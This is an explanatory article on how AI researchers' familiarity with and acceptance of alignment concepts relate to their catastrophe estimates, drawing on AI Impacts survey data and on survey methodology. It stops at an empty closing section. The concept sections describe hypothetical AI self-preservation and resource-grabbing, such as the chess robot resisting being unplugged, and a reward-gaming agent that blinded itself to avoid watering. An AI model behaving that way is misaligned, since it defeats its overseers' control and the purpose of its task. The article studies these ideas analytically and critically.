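# Acceptance of core alignment concepts and AI researchers' catastrophe estimates

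## What the surveys measure, and how a belief could predict a risk estimate

Over the past decade, several research groups have surveyed artificial intelligence (AI) researchers about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a disaster of comparable severity and permanence. The probability a respondent gives is a catastrophe estimate, informally a "p(doom)". In some of these surveys, the groups also asked whether respondents had heard of the ideas behind this worry, whether they believed them, and how much they thought the underlying problems mattered. Do researchers who know or accept these ideas give higher catastrophe estimates than those who don't, and if so, why?

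The effect of teaching researchers the alignment arguments depends on why accepting core alignment concepts is linked to higher risk estimates. If researchers give low estimates because they have never encountered the arguments, a good lecture should raise those estimates. If the researchers who read the arguments are mostly people who were already worried, the lecture will do little. If the link comes from a questionnaire's wording, it is evidence about the survey method rather than about what shapes researchers' estimates.

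### The ideas behind the worry

The *alignment problem* is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people want and not something subtly different. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, compared it to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that his food did too. Designers give a system a quantity to maximise that depends on only some features of the world, and a strong optimiser will often push the other features to extremes. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a small real case in which an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

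*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in conference proceedings in February 2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He gave the example of a chess robot in a March 2008 talk, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A robot that picks whichever action leads to the most chess has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play chess while it is switched off. It has the same sort of reason to copy itself onto other machines and take other people's computing power, even if nobody has programmed fear or greed into it.

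In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the idea of instrumental convergence and stated it in general form. He inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. Even an agent with a very modest goal may pursue them. After making the 32 paperclips it set out to make, it could still use resources to check and recheck the count, as long as nothing else would serve the goal better.

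Bostrom's formulation combines several claims, and a reader may accept one but doubt another. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power is useful for most goals from the claim that most intelligent agents would pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that they would pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Only this last claim is strong enough to support an argument for catastrophe. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

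The *orthogonality thesis*, also from Bostrom's paper, is the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. For example, a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. A natural objection is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which leaves open whether a fully *rational* being would have to be moral. The thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom does not infer from it that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked, though he does think a machine that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human values.

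Believing that advanced systems will tend to seek power does not by itself give an estimate of catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) says the argument also needs the premises that developers can't be very confident, before releasing a system, that they have trained an unwanted tendency out of it, and that a system with superhuman abilities which valued power as a means would endanger humanity. Joe Carlsmith's well-known version has six premises. People can disagree about each additional premise. Suppose a researcher gives 90% to the claim that advanced systems will tend to seek power, 20% to developers failing to remove the tendency if it exists, and 10% to such a failure ending in permanent disaster. Multiplying these gives 1.8%. A colleague who gives 50% at every step gets 12.5%, about seven times as high, despite being much less convinced of instrumental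 convergence.

### Recognition, acceptance and importance

*Recognition* means having heard of a concept or being able to explain it, whether or not one believes it. Severin Field (2025) measured it in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking AI experts how familiar they were with terms such as "instrumental convergence", on a five-step scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

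*Acceptance* is believing that the claim behind a concept is true. Field came close to measuring this too, by asking the same people how far they agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. This statement describes most of instrumental convergence without naming it, so a respondent could agree with it and still tick "Never heard of it" for the term. A respondent could also agree for an unrelated reason, such as thinking that a system trained on human writing might pick up a human attachment to staying alive.

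An *importance rating* is a judgement of how much a problem matters. The best-known one comes from AI Impacts, the research group behind the largest surveys of AI researchers, which condensed Russell's comment into a short passage (published separately as *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*) and asked respondents whether the argument points at an important problem. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the answers ranged from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field". Respondents also rated how valuable and how hard the problem was compared with other problems in AI. The scale is slightly odd because its bottom answer denies that there is a problem at all, while someone who accepts every step of Russell's reasoning could still choose the answer just above it, "not an important problem", if they think other things matter more.

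Two invented respondents show how recognizing a concept can differ from accepting it. Ana builds speech-recognition systems and has never heard the phrase "instrumental convergence", but when somebody describes the chess robot to her, she says any competent planner would behave that way. She calls the problem very important because she has lost months to systems that hit their targets in useless ways. Her catastrophe estimate is 1%, since she expects engineers to catch such faults well before they do lasting harm. Her colleague Ben has read Omohundro and Bostrom closely and thinks they are wrong about real machines, yet his estimate is 15% because he fears what governments will do with AI in a war. A researcher who measured only recognition would count the pair as evidence that knowing the concepts goes with worrying, but one who measured acceptance would find that the person who rejects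 the concepts is the more worried.

Ben's mixture of knowledge and disbelief is easy to find in print. Thorstad knows the literature on instrumental convergence in detail and argues that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish the version that catastrophe requires. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) clearly explains the orthogonality thesis, then rejects the separation of intelligence from goals as highly unrealistic, arguing that what an evolved creature learns depends from the start on what it needs to survive and flourish. Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but says he is not sure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces his case to a line about a chess player that should avoid being turned off. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows it easily, while very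 smart people who have heard the argument continue to dispute it.

Education researchers have struggled with the same distinction in teaching evolution. *Understanding and acceptance of the theory of evolution in high school students* describes a lack of consensus in the literature. Some studies find that understanding and acceptance go together, while some researchers suggest that students can have either without the other.

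### Probabilities and agreement ratings

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. It defined HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the last. By 2023 AI Impacts was also asking directly for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The two questions differ in their assumptions and in how bad the outcome has to be, but respondents answer both with probabilities, so an answer of 10% is twice an answer of 5%.

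Unlike a probability estimate, an agreement rating has no unit. Field asked respondents to rate nine statements on a five-point Likert scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement was that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. It gave no point of comparison, so a researcher with an estimate of 5% might agree because their colleagues talk about 50%, while another with the same estimate might disagree because their colleagues dismiss the subject. Another statement was that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A 1% chance of extinction is enough to be concerned about, so people with estimates of 1% and 60% could both choose "strongly agree".

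In economics, *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) argued for asking people directly for their subjective probabilities. Delavande and Manski, in *Probabilistic Polling and Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, then asked the same American voters both verbal and percentage questions. The two kinds of answer put people in much the same order, but the percentages improved predictions of how people actually voted beyond what the verbal answers could provide. Psychologists have also found that a word like "likely" stands for different numbers with different people, and even with the same person in different contexts. Agreement ratings are therefore probably a fair guide to who is more worried than whom, but not to how worried anyone is. A study that links familiarity to agreement ratings has not yet linked it to catastrophe estimates. Percentage estimates of extinction risk have their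 own weakness, because nobody can check them against an outcome as Delavande and Manski checked their voters' answers against an election.

### What a correlation can show

Researchers usually summarise a link between two measurements with Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. *Of cheese and bedsheets*, an introduction to the subject, offers the length of a pregnancy and the baby's weight as a positive correlation, and daily cigarettes and life expectancy as a probable negative one. A value of 0 means no straight-line relation. For *n* people with measurements *x* and *y*, the formula is

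r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / [(n − 1) · s(x) · s(y)]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and s(x) and s(y) the standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers spread. If *x* is familiarity with a concept and *y* a catastrophe estimate, a respondent who is above average on both, or below average on both, pushes *r* up. A respondent who is high on one and low on the other pulls it down.

The square of *r* is the proportion of the variation in *y* that one could predict from *x* (Rusakov, 2022, *A misadventure of the correlation coefficient*). This is because, when *x* and *y* are measured in standard deviations from their averages, each has a variance of 1 and the straight line that best predicts *y* is *y* = *rx*. The line's predictions have a variance of *r*², and the remaining 1 − *r*² is variation the line misses.

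Middling correlations are less impressive than they sound. An *r* of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variance. If catastrophe estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, someone guessing a researcher's estimate with no other information will typically miss by about 20 points. Knowing the researcher's familiarity score, if it correlates with the estimates at 0.3, reduces the typical miss to about 19 points. Fields differ on whether 0.3 counts as weak. *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software* repeats Jacob Cohen's labels, with 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, while Rusakov reports a rule of thumb among biologists that anything under 0.3 is weak and only values above 0.7 are strong.

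*Of cheese and bedsheets* notes that Pearson's *r* assumes measurements on a scale with equal steps. Field converted familiarity answers into the numbers 0 to 4, which treats the distance from "Never heard of it" to "Heard of it" as equal to the distance from "Know a fair amount" to "Know it well". This equal spacing is an assumption, though many social scientists make it with questionnaire answers and it often works well enough.

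Swapping *x* and *y* also leaves *r* unchanged, so the number cannot distinguish knowledge that produces worry from worry that leads people to acquire knowledge. *Teaching genetics prior to teaching evolution improves evolution understanding but not acceptance* gives an example. Students' understanding and acceptance of evolution had a correlation of 0.18, which makes *r*² about 3%. Teaching genetics first improved their understanding but had no demonstrable further effect on their acceptance. The proposed explanation is that a small gain in understanding would change acceptance by too little for the study to detect, but even that calculation assumes that understanding affects acceptance.

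### How the link could arise

The *learning explanation* is that understanding the arguments causes people to raise their estimates. A strong version of this idea in science education is the "deficit model". *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap* describes it as the view that lack of knowledge is the only barrier between students and acceptance of evolution. For AI, Field proposes the milder view that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

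If that is right, teaching people the concepts should move their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) has the simplest design for testing this, in which the same audience at Harvard University answered questions before and after an event on the subject. In before-and-after comparisons, though, listeners may guess what the organisers hope to hear. Field's survey guarded against this by randomly assigning respondents one of four readings, one of which was an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level machines. But the readings took less than five minutes, and some researchers have considered these arguments for years, so a null result would count against quick persuasion without ruling out slow persuasion. Learning the concepts could also lower some estimates, if a person who had vaguely feared the worst came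 to think, with Thorstad, that the arguments fall short.

The *selection explanation* is the reverse, that people encounter the concepts because they are already worried or work among worried people. A safety researcher, for example, might take the job out of worry and then hear about "instrumental convergence" in the first week. If this explanation is right, the link should shrink when safety specialists are excluded.

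Suppose a survey includes 90 general AI researchers, half of whom know the term, and both halves give an average estimate of 5%. Now add 10 safety specialists who all know the term and give an average estimate of 40%. In the pooled sample, the people who know the term average 11.4% and the rest average 5%, even though knowing the term makes no difference among the general researchers.

Dropping the specialists is a crude test, however. Some of them may have joined the field because the arguments persuaded them, so removing them removes the clearest cases of learning along with the cases of selection. It also narrows the range of both measurements, which tends to weaken a correlation whatever caused it. Selection can also affect who answers the survey. Field warns that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and sceptics less likely. If knowing the terms and being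 worried each make a person more likely to reply, the link between the two can differ between respondents and researchers in general.

According to the *framing explanation*, the wording, order, or overlap of the survey questions produces the link. A respondent who has just called a problem very important may feel some pressure to give a substantial probability of disaster. Overlap is harder to spot. If an item meant to measure belief in a concept already contains the conclusion that AI is dangerous, its correlation with a danger estimate is partly a correlation of one opinion with itself. There is a parallel in research on evolution, where the title of *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance* suggests that confusing knowledge of evolution with acceptance of it may contribute to a measured knowledge gap between religious and non-religious people.

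If framing affects the link between a belief and a risk estimate, the link should change with the wording or order of the questions. AI Impacts gave its 2016 respondents random subsets of the questions, and a design like that lets analysts compare people who read an argument before giving a probability with people who never saw it. A link that holds across several wordings and orders is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them, though it might still come from selection.

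A fourth possibility is a *shared cause*. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years has a practical reason to read about alignment. They also have a reason to give a higher catastrophe estimate, because there is less time to make such systems safe. Familiarity and estimates would then rise together even if neither influenced the other. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 item were all asked to assume that HLMI will exist, which removes part of this shared cause, but they could still imagine it arriving in ten years or in a hundred.

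The natural check is to compare people who expect powerful AI at about the same time. Statisticians do this with a partial correlation. Where *z* is how soon a respondent expects it, the correlation between *x* and *y* with *z* held fixed is

r(xy·z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

Suppose familiarity and risk estimates correlate at 0.25, and each correlates at 0.5 with expecting AI soon. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.25 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0, so the link between familiarity and risk estimates disappears when expecting AI soon is held fixed. Learning could still play a part, because reading the arguments may have led people to expect AI sooner, and that expectation may have made them more worried. If so, holding the expectation fixed hides the effect the analyst was looking for.

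## AI Impacts surveys: researchers judge Stuart Russell's argument, 2016 to 2023

In each of its surveys, AI Impacts asked respondents how likely HLMI was to turn out extremely badly, and asked many of them to judge Russell's argument. The wording has hardly changed since 2016, so the answers can be compared across surveys.

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Around 350 people answered in 2016. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew 738 responses from about 4,271 researchers contacted (17%). The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also included researchers who had published in four more conferences and journals, and drew 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses (15%). Katja Grace, who has led all the surveys, defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025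 and wrote that the response rate was somewhat higher in 2016 than in 2023.

Low response rates matter most if worried people are more likely to reply. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment increased replies. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked up public details of 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. But just 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people already strongly interested in the subject were a small part of the sample.

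### What respondents read

AI Impacts first showed respondents a short passage in Russell's words. He writes that the main concern is advanced AI's ability to make high-quality decisions, not emergent consciousness. Quality here means the expected utility of the results. He gives two reasons why this is a problem. The first is misspecified goals. The utility function, which is the quantity the system tries to maximise, may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. The second is instrumental convergence.

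In the rest of the passage, Russell argues that an optimiser often pushes whatever its objective leaves out to extremes. For example, suppose a program plans a lorry driver's day, and every hour on the road produces five deliveries. With *r* hours of rest, the driver makes 5(24 − *r*) deliveries. A program that maximises only deliveries sets *r* to 0. If its designers add a term for the value of rest, say 30√*r*, an equally competent program maximises 5(24 − *r*) + 30√*r* and chooses nine hours of rest.

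Respondents then rated the problem's importance, the value of working on it today and its difficulty. A researcher who has often seen systems exploit a badly written objective, but who finds the idea of machines gathering resources fanciful, can give only one importance rating for both ideas. Answers elsewhere in the 2023 survey suggest that this combination of views is common. AI Impacts asked roughly 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint version) reports that 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent put below an even chance.

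The match with Russell's two reasons is loose, because finding an unexpected route to a goal is not always a fault, and someone might expect only systems more capable than those of 2043 to seek power. Still, his first reason probably has much wider support than his second, so a high importance rating is poor evidence that a respondent accepts instrumental convergence.

### How they answered

| Question | Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
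|---|---|---|---|
| Does it point at an important problem? | Not a real problem | 4% | 5% |
| | Not an important problem | 14% | 9% |
| | Moderately important | 24% | 32% |
| | Very important | 37% | 41% |
| | Among the most important in the field | 21% | 13% |
| Value of working on it today | Much less valuable | 10% | 8% |
| | Less valuable | 30% | 22% |
| | As valuable as other problems | 33% | 39% |
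| | More valuable | 19% | 22% |
| | Much more valuable | 8% | 9% |
| Difficulty | Much easier | 5% | 3% |
| | Easier | 9% | 10% |
| | As hard as other problems | 29% | 30% |
| | Harder | 31% | 36% |
| | Much harder | 26% | 21% |

AI Impacts reported, in round figures, that two thirds of respondents in 2016 called the problem at least moderately important and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. Those shares rose to 82% and 60% in 2022, and to 86% and 70% in 2023. Grace and colleagues also report that respondents rated the problem as harder in the two later surveys than in 2016.

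Most of the rise in importance came between 2016 and 2022. After that the answers moved towards the middle, and the share choosing "among the most important problems in the field" fell from 21% to 13%. Could that be chance? In 2023, 1,322 people answered the importance question. In 2022 the number was probably about 270, since 536 people finished the survey and 263 answered a more general question about safety research that seems to have gone to the other half. With samples of those sizes, the standard error of the difference is

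√(0.21 × 0.79/270 + 0.13 × 0.87/1,322) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. The eight-point fall is about three times as large, so sampling error alone is an unlikely explanation. The combined share for the top two answers fell only from 58% to 54%, which could easily be chance.

### Important, but not more valuable to work on

In 2023, 54% of respondents put the problem in one of the top two importance categories, but only 31% thought working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Another 30% thought it was less valuable.

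Part of this gap arises because respondents rated importance on an absolute scale but value relative to other AI problems, and not every problem can be more valuable than the rest. The 2023 answers on value are almost perfectly balanced around "as valuable", so respondents as a group treated Russell's problem as a typical AI research problem. That is still a low rating for a problem described as a possible threat to humanity.

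The word "today" probably matters too, because someone can take a problem seriously but think it is too early to work on it. In 2016, 74 respondents described what they saw as the most important misunderstandings behind people's concerns about AI. AI Impacts classified the answers, and the largest group, 13 respondents, said people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress.

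Researchers rated the problem as more valuable as they came to expect HLMI sooner, but the ratings did not rise in proportion to the change in timing. From 2016 to 2022, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI shortened from 45 years away to 37, and the share calling the problem at least as valuable as others rose from a third to 60%. By 2023, the forecast had shortened to 24 years and the share had risen to 70%. The share rose more in the period when the forecast changed less, so researchers must have had reasons besides timing for revising their view.

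The problem's perceived difficulty could also lower value ratings. In both 2022 and 2023, 57% of respondents called the problem harder or much harder than others in AI. The value of a month's work depends on how much the problem matters and how much progress a month is likely to bring, so a researcher who sees no promising approach can consistently call the problem very important but less valuable to work on. Another might argue that work on a hard problem is more valuable because it needs an early start. The published percentages don't show which view was more common, because they don't break down value ratings by difficulty rating.

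In 2023, 70% of those who received the general question wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it does now, so general hostility to such research is a poor explanation. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, with examples that included interpretability and policy work, and asked how much priority it should have compared with the present. A respondent could therefore want more safety research without thinking that Russell's problem should come first.

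When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals was not among the five scenarios most often rated that way. Of the 671 people who answered a question about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% attributed those concerns "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. So it seems quite possible to think both that Russell has identified a real and important problem and that most public alarm about AI is mistaken.

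### The estimates over the same years

All respondents received the question about HLMI's long-run effect on humanity. The last two rows of the table below give the median and then the mean probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem at least moderately important | about two thirds | 82% | 86% |
| At least as valuable to work on as other problems | about a third | 60% | 70% |
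| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |

AI Impacts' summary gives only the median for 2016. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar group of researchers a reworded version of the question, and the median was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts warns against direct comparison because Zhang's team also changed the definition of HLMI.

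Between 2016 and 2022, many more researchers came to see Russell's problem as important, while the median catastrophe estimate stayed at 5%. This suggests that wider endorsement of the argument is not enough to change the typical researcher's estimate much, but it is weak evidence about whether endorsement affects estimates at all.

This median reflects changes in opinion poorly, because people asked for small probabilities tend to give round numbers such as 0%, 5% and 10%. In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave 0%, while 48% gave 10% or more. If three more in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. By 2023 the share giving at least 10% had fallen ten points to 38%, but the median was still 5%.

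Endorsement also changed too little to reveal even a strong effect on researchers' estimates. Suppose that coming to see the problem as at least moderately important raises a person's estimate by 10 percentage points, a large increase in a group whose median is 5%. The share holding that view rose by about 15 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, so the average estimate would rise by 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the difference between the two years' averages would have a standard error of about 1.4 points from sampling alone, so a 1.5-point rise would be very hard to detect.

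Endorsement of the argument and catastrophe estimates could even be strongly linked within each survey while moving in opposite directions between surveys. For example, half of researchers might endorse the argument one year and give an average estimate of 12%, while the other half give 4%, making the overall average 8%. A few years later, 80% might endorse it, but improved safety techniques might have lowered each group's average by three points, to 9% and 1%. The overall average would then have fallen to 7.4% despite the rise in endorsement, even though endorsers' average estimate was eight points higher than their colleagues' in both years.

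Something like this might have happened between 2022 and 2023, when the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9% and the share of researchers calling the problem at least moderately important rose slightly. But the share in the top importance category fell, so strong endorsement and high estimates may instead have declined together. Both readings rely heavily on one pair of surveys, whose samples differed in several ways.

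The change in venues is the most visible difference, but it is probably less serious than the incomplete responses. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, but in 2022 only 73% did. If people with little interest in long-run risk were more likely to give up in 2022, those who remained would have been more worried than the researchers who started, and part of the later fall would be an artefact. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of some questions in 2023. The mean answer to a direct question about extinction or similar disempowerment barely moved that year, from 15.7% to 16.2%, which is another reason to doubt that researchers became much less worried.

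It would be better to follow the same people over time. In 2022 AI Impacts began a "matched panel" to do this. It contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or Zhang's 2019 survey, and gave them questions they had answered before. An analyst could then check whether the people whose importance ratings went up also raised their estimates, without worrying that one year's sample was more anxious than another's. AI Impacts' report on the 2022 survey contains no results from the panel.

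### The missing cross-tabulation

Nobody appears to have published a table of catastrophe estimates grouped by respondents' answers about Russell's problem, which would be the most direct evidence. The preprint, including its appendices, and the main text of the journal version report the two sets of answers separately. If such a table exists, it is most likely in the journal paper's later appendices, which include a figure on the Russell answers, or in Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, posted on the AI Impacts blog in December 2024 with new charts and open code. Other reuse of the data has focused on timing. For example, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) covers how to turn respondents' forecasts into a single curve.

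The omission is a little surprising, because AI Impacts has done similar work on another subject. For its 2016 survey, it published correlations between answers to pairs of questions about an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Each correlation used the respondents who had received both questions.

Anyone could now do the same for Russell's argument, since the anonymised 2023 responses are public. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different questions at each stage. Everyone received the question about HLMI's overall effect, and 2,704 people answered it. About half were then asked about Russell's argument, and the other half received the general question about safety research. Roughly 1,300 people should therefore have given both an importance rating and a probability for an extremely bad outcome. Because the assignment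 was random, these people should resemble the other respondents, and the missing answers from everyone else do not themselves add bias.

The analyst would group those 1,300 or so rows by importance rating and calculate the median estimate, the mean and the share of estimates that are at least 10% for each of the five groups. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of people's answers, would suit the data better than Pearson's *r*, because the importance scale has no fixed unit and a few very high estimates could dominate the result. With 1,300 people, the margin of error on a weak correlation would be about 0.05 either way, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be distinguishable from zero.

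Comparisons between the two extreme groups would be less precise. About 66 people called the problem "not a real problem" and about 172 put it among the most important in the field. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between their average estimates would have a standard error of 2.9 points, so a gap of six points or more would be fairly convincing.

The analyst could then repeat the exercise for the value and difficulty ratings. Difficulty might be the more interesting of the two, because someone who thinks the problem is important has little reason to expect a disaster from it if they also think it is easy, and more reason if they think it is very hard. The analyst could also compare people who expect HLMI at similar times, to see how much of any link between the ratings and catastrophe estimates comes from expected timing.

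None of this would show that accepting the argument causes higher estimates. AI Impacts randomised which questions people received, not what they believed, so a positive correlation would fit the learning explanation and the selection explanation equally well. Respondents also seem to have estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome before they read Russell's passage. In the AI Impacts post, Grace explains that human extinction first comes up on the survey's third page, as an example of such an outcome. If they did give the estimate first, the passage can't have influenced it, but someone who had just put 20% on an extremely bad outcome might feel obliged to call the problem important.

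The same randomisation does allow a small experiment on persuasion. The survey ended with a second question, directly about extinction or similar disempowerment, which about half of the respondents answered after reading Russell's passage and half without having read it. If the passage raises estimates, those who read it should give higher answers on average. For the most widely used wording, each group should have about 660 people, enough to detect an average difference of two and a half or three points. The comparison group is an imperfect control, because the general safety question mentions research on long-term existential risks as an example. But the experiment would test the argument on working AI researchers, most of whom had not chosen to hear it.

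### The 2024 survey

Grace wrote in October 2025 that she had run the survey again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". They do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. They could show whether the share of researchers choosing the top importance category, which fell between 2022 and 2023, kept falling.

According to the AI Impacts post, people who declined to take part in the 2024 survey were given a link where they could say why, and 12 of the tens of thousands invited did so. Two of the 12 said they wanted, among other motives, to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI progress or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Some sceptics therefore stay away from the survey because of their views, though 12 replies are far too few to show how many.

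## AI Impacts surveys: question wording and prior thought about AI's effects

In 2022 AI Impacts added direct questions about extinction to its survey because Grace had come to think that "extremely bad" left it unclear how bad an outcome had to be. Each respondent received one version of the question at random. The versions differed by only a few words, so comparing the responses provides a small test of the framing explanation. AI Impacts also asked everyone how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which gives a rough idea of whether people who have thought more about the subject give higher estimates.

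### Three ways of asking about extinction

Every version asked for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In the general wording, the cause was "future AI advances". In the control wording, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 AI Impacts added a 100-year wording, which was the general wording with a time limit. Grace and colleagues report these results:

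| Wording | Year | Respondents | Mean (SD) | Median | Interquartile range | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% (22.1) | 5% | 19 | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% (23) | 5% | 19 | 47% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% (26.2) | 10% | 29 | – |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% (26) | 10% | 29 | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% (22.2) | 5% | 19.9 | 41% |

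The interquartile range is the difference, in percentage points, between the answer a quarter of the way up the list and the answer three quarters of the way up.

Any disaster caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also caused by future AI advances. The general wording covers other disasters too, such as a war fought with weapons that AI helped to design, so the outcome in the control wording can't be the more likely of the two. Yet the people who received the control wording gave higher answers in both years. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace called this odd and suggested that it might only be because different people got the two questions.

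With about 150 people in each group, that was a reasonable suspicion. The 2022 means differ by 4.8 points with a standard error of 2.7, so chance could easily account for the gap. The larger 2023 groups give a difference of 3.2 points, with a standard error of

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2

so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in a hundred. Averaging the two years, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a difference of about 3.5 points and a standard error of 1.1.

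Most of the answers are bunched near zero, with a long tail of high ones. The calculation still works tolerably well for means in groups of this size, but a fairly small number of very high answers can move a mean. The medians are less help, because round-number answers again exaggerate a small change. The median jumps from 5% to 10% because the share of people answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%. That rise has a standard error of 2.4 points, so it would not be convincing alone. More of the difference seems to lie among the higher answers. The lower quartile is about 1% in both groups, but the upper quartile is about 20% for the general wording and 30% for the control wording.

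The effect is also small compared with the disagreement among researchers. Wording accounts for less than half of 1% of the variance in the 2023 answers to these two versions (*r* of about 0.06), so it can't explain why one researcher answers 1% and another 50%. But 3.2 points is a fifth of the general wording's mean, a large increase from a change that should have lowered it.

### Why mentioning control might raise an estimate

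Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy, a name Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave it in the early 1980s. One group of their subjects gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a deadly flood than another group gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The earthquake makes the flood easier to picture. In the same way, naming the control problem can itself raise an estimate, because "inability to control" may suggest to respondents how AI could end in disaster, while "future AI advances" leaves them to think of a way themselves.

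Alternatively, some respondents may have misread the question. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that humans will lose control of advanced AI, and a 40% chance of extinction if they do. The correct answer to the control wording is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. A hurried reader could take the question to mean "if humans can't control AI, how likely is extinction?" and answer 40%. If about one respondent in nine made a mistake of that size, that would explain the whole 3.2-point gap.

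Even if the phrase about control is what raised the answers, it may have done so by reminding people of a danger they had left out of their thinking, which would be a very small case of learning, or by making the danger vivid only while they answered. A survey could test this by asking some people the control question first and then the general question. People who had learned something should raise their general estimate too. AI Impacts gave each respondent only one version, so its data can't separate the two explanations.

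The 100-year wording also describes part of what the general wording covers, and its mean is lower, as it should be, by 1.8 points (standard error 1.1). There is a larger inconsistency between the direct questions and the earlier one about HLMI's long-run effect. In 2023, respondents gave an average of only 9% to an "extremely bad" outcome but 16.2% under the general wording, though almost anyone would call extinction extremely bad. The earlier question made them divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have left less for the worst one. That can't be the full explanation, because the corresponding means were much closer in 2022, at 14% and 15.7%.

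Researchers' forecasts of timing depend far more on wording. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but it did not reach 50% for machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. But some wording changes make no detectable difference. AI Impacts asked some people a general question about safety research and gave half of them an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. The two halves wanted about the same priority for safety research.

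### How much respondents had thought about the subject

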